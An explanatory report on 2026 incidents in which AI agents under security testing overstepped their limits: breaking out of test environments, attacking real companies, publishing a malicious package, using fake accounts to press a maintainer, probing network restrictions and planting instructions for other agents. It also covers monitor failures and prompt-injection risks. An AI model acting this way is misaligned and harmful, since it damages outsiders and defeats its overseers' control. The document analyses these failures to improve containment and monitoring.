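A mine manager can check a fence for gaps by walking along it, but a software agent's environment is closed only by its configuration, such as network rules, account permissions and a list of tools. One wrong setting can open it without anyone noticing. Even correct settings may let in text from strangers. An environment that was closed when a company approved it can also open later, when someone adds a tool or updates the model.

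### Test environments that turned out to be open

Developers measure how well a model can hack by giving it a made-up network and asking it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. To see its full ability, they usually turn off the safeguards that stop customers from using it to hack. This is safe only if the model can't harm anyone outside the exercise.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI says it turned off internet access for some tasks but let models install software through an internal service, so the boundary had an opening even as designed.

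The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own security tests. In six of them, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had left a connection open. OpenAI later disclosed that Irregular had made the same mistake with some OpenAI models, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*.

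The three Claude models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and continued after identifying the company as real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a company's application, but stopped after identifying its target as unrelated to the exercise.

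Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a seventh run, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access in one exercise so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise. In ten of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world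 harm.

The agents never broke out of AISI's sandbox. AISI had relied on them to keep to the task. OpenAI reports that the task's instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. But nobody had told the agents not to deceive people on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake.

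### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model was training on a task that involved finding obscure information offline. When its searches failed, it probed the network restrictions until it reached an outside chatbot. It sent the chatbot a test question about France, then 18 requests for help with its task. An automatic shut-off failed to trigger, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

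Asking a chatbot for help is much less serious than breaking into a company, but OpenAI still paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Every run that relied on the same assumption had therefore lost part of its justification.

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October without live internet access. Its models now practise on a stored copy of web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This is safer, but stored pages don't change and nobody writes back, so the results are weaker evidence of how the models would perform on the live web. OpenAI believes that training and most evaluation don't need live access.

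Even the new environment isn't completely sealed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept a few connections for measurement, logging and authentication. It then had agents attack its defences, and they gained limited internet access through flaws in almost every one of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has fixed these flaws. But it says complete isolation isn't yet feasible because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections, as TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports.

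The incidents had different causes:

| | Internet access that testers intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, July** | None | Models broke out of the test environment |
| **Anthropic, found in July and August** | None | Models used a connection that testers didn't know was open |
| **AISI, July** | Open, for downloading tools | Agents used it against outsiders |
| **OpenAI, September** | None | A model found a gap in the restrictions |

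Meta also gave a model internet access by mistake, and the model exploited a weakness at another company. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's cases shared a lack of monitoring. That fits Anthropic, which found one break-in seven months late, and AISI, whose general security monitoring raised the alarm on the fourth day. It fits OpenAI's September incident less well, because the run continued for hours after the alert.

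### What the models concluded about where they were

A driverless car can locate itself using satellites and a map, but an agent has to work out where it is largely from text, including a prompt that may be wrong. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its own prompts had misinformed the models. In September, after more analysis, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued the task recklessly.

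Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the environment was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. When outside systems began installing the package, it assumed the installations were part of the exercise. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier context. The fresh copies were much more likely to read the outputs as signs of a real system, so the model could interpret the evidence correctly.

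AISI tested how much evidence it would take to stop the attack on the software project (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was using just before the attack and added statements that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue with simulated tools. In separate runs, they asked it whether the attack would do harm.

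With about four of the 16 statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample even with all 16. An explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples, or 12%, though the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Five of the other six models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

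The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked. But it also wrote more often that it might be in an alignment test, so it may behave differently in real use.

The replay really was a simulation, so a model that ignored the added statements was right that nobody would get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. The use of a simulation is some reason to doubt the exact rates, but it doesn't explain the original incidents, in which Mythos 5 used similar reasoning about real people.

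Anthropic's replay of its own incident gave a slightly better result. Hints that the environment was real made little difference there too, but Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because AISI had allowed agents to use the internet. Anthropic's prompt had ruled out internet access, so proof of a real connection contradicted the premise of the exercise.

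An agent would need to be extremely confident that it was in a simulation before ignoring the risk. Suppose finishing an exercise is worth $100, and an action would cost a real company $1 million. If s is the probability that the environment is simulated, the action is worthwhile only if:

(1 − s) × $1,000,000 < $100

s > 0.9999

An agent that is 99% sure should still stop. The incidents also suggest that criminals could easily trick an agent by telling it that their real target is part of an exercise.

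### Closed stages with fewer safeguards

Because developers expect a closed stage to contain early failures, they often relax other safeguards there. Suppose the boundary fails in 1 run out of 1,000, the model then always attacks someone outside, and the usual safeguards would block 99% of attacks:

Boundary and safeguards: 0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000 runs

Boundary alone: 1 in 1,000 runs

Turning off the safeguards makes a harmful run 100 times as likely, even when the boundary is just as good. Anthropic found that the filters on a later public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Its customers were better protected in this respect than the outsiders its tests happened to reach.

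A developer that needs the safeguards off to measure a model's full ability has to treat the boundary as the only protection and test it accordingly. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models' use of code and internet tools in research, then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it again.

### Strangers' text inside closed systems

An agent that reads company email deals with strangers even if every network setting is correct, because anyone who knows the address can write to it. A low success rate for each attack offers limited comfort. If a hostile email has a 1% chance of misleading the agent, and 200 arrive in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

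1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

This assumes independent attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure would do better.

Outside text can also lose the label that identifies it as external. Suppose one agent summarises a supplier's email in the company's database, and another agent reads the summary a week later. The second agent sees what looks like an internal note, but its key sentence may have come from someone outside the company.

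Something similar happened between agents in AISI's incident. Mythos 5 tried to plant instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. One agent also left public messages telling others on the same exercise how to reuse accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. AISI was testing these agents independently, but the open internet connected them. Some of their misbehaviour was therefore linked, so the nine bad runs out of 43 shouldn't count as nine independent failures.

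The harm from outside material depends heavily on what the receiving system can do with it. One of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package was a security company's scanner, which routinely takes in public packages to check for malware. Anthropic believes that the scanner treated these packages as safe to install. From there, the model got into more of the company's systems. In AISI's case, a member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it only inside an isolated environment.

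A company can't keep strangers' text away from an agent whose job is to read it, but it can withhold the tools that would let a misleading email cause a payment or a leak. Alternatively, it can give those tools to a separate agent that never sees the raw text and accepts only a few fixed kinds of request.

### Changes after approval

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, but it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. That approval would have been out of date even if the network settings had not changed.

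Hsu and colleagues try to prevent this by making their profiles for bank agents lapse after a material change. Each deployment's record includes the catalogues of outside tool servers, because a supplier could add a function to a catalogue and extend an agent's reach without any decision by the bank. Some changes cancel the approval, some require partial retesting, and others have no effect.

Here is how a company might apply this to the invoice agent that drafts entries for a clerk:

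| Change | What happens to the approval |
|---|---|
| **A new supplier joins the register** | It stands, because registered suppliers are already in the domain |
| **The company starts accepting scanned invoices** | It stands for other documents; testers try the agent on scans |
| **The company updates the model** | Tests of the agent's judgement lapse; tests of its credentials still hold |
| **Someone adds a payment tool** | It lapses completely |

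Partial retesting matters because an approval of the whole deployment would rarely last. If a deployment has ten components and each independently has a 10% chance of changing each month, the chance that nothing changes in a month is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A company that had to repeat every test after every change would be tempted to stop recording small changes.

AISI's experience is a good argument for this proposal, but automatic lapsing works only for changes that the deployer can see. A supplier might replace its billing clerk with an agent that can send a hundred versions of a disputed invoice in an hour. Nothing in the buyer's configuration would change, so the buyer would also have to watch for changes in what it receives, such as a sudden rise in volume.

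### Limits that hold whatever the agent concludes

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI now similarly requires limits on access to hold even during sustained and sophisticated attempts to get around them.

Some evidence suggests that software can enforce limits well. Bensalem and colleagues cite one tool that prevented unsafe actions in over 90% of cases with coding agents, and another that achieved perfect compliance with rules about the order of actions in retail and airline tests. But somebody had to write those rules beforehand, and a rule against attacking outsiders doesn't help if the software has the wrong list of who is inside. In a harder test, OpenAI attacked its own defences and found many flaws in an environment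 it had already tightened.

A simple check could have caught Anthropic's mistake. Before each run, a separate program tries to reach the internet from inside the test environment, and the run starts only if that attempt fails. Anthropic acknowledges that validating every access path beforehand would have helped. Such a check wouldn't catch a flaw that only a very capable model can find, so testers also need to watch the run.

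UK AISI paused its highest-risk tests while it tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. It was ready to resume most evaluations around the start of October (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

A monitor should not depend on the agent's account of its environment. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others. In the Mythos 5 case, they classified the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

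### Agents that stop outside their domain

Bensalem and colleagues' design includes a layer that checks the surroundings against the ODD. For a software agent, this layer could use network records. A connection to an unlisted address would end the run, even if the agent had a good explanation for it.

The evidence that agents will stop by themselves is mixed. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack, but when the company replayed the run, the model usually carried on. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. In a replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed AISI's incident, Mythos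 5 attacked in 83% of its runs and three other models attacked in 0 to 13% of theirs. Better models clearly help, but even the lower rates are far too high for a developer to rely on the agent alone.

An agent also needs a working way to stop. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A test can provide a way to stop, much as a road shoulder does for a car, by letting the agent report that the target looks real or the task looks impossible, and then ending the run. Testers have to accept that report as a valid result, or they will teach agents to keep looking for another way to complete the task. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise with no solution inside its scope, to check whether a new model gives up.
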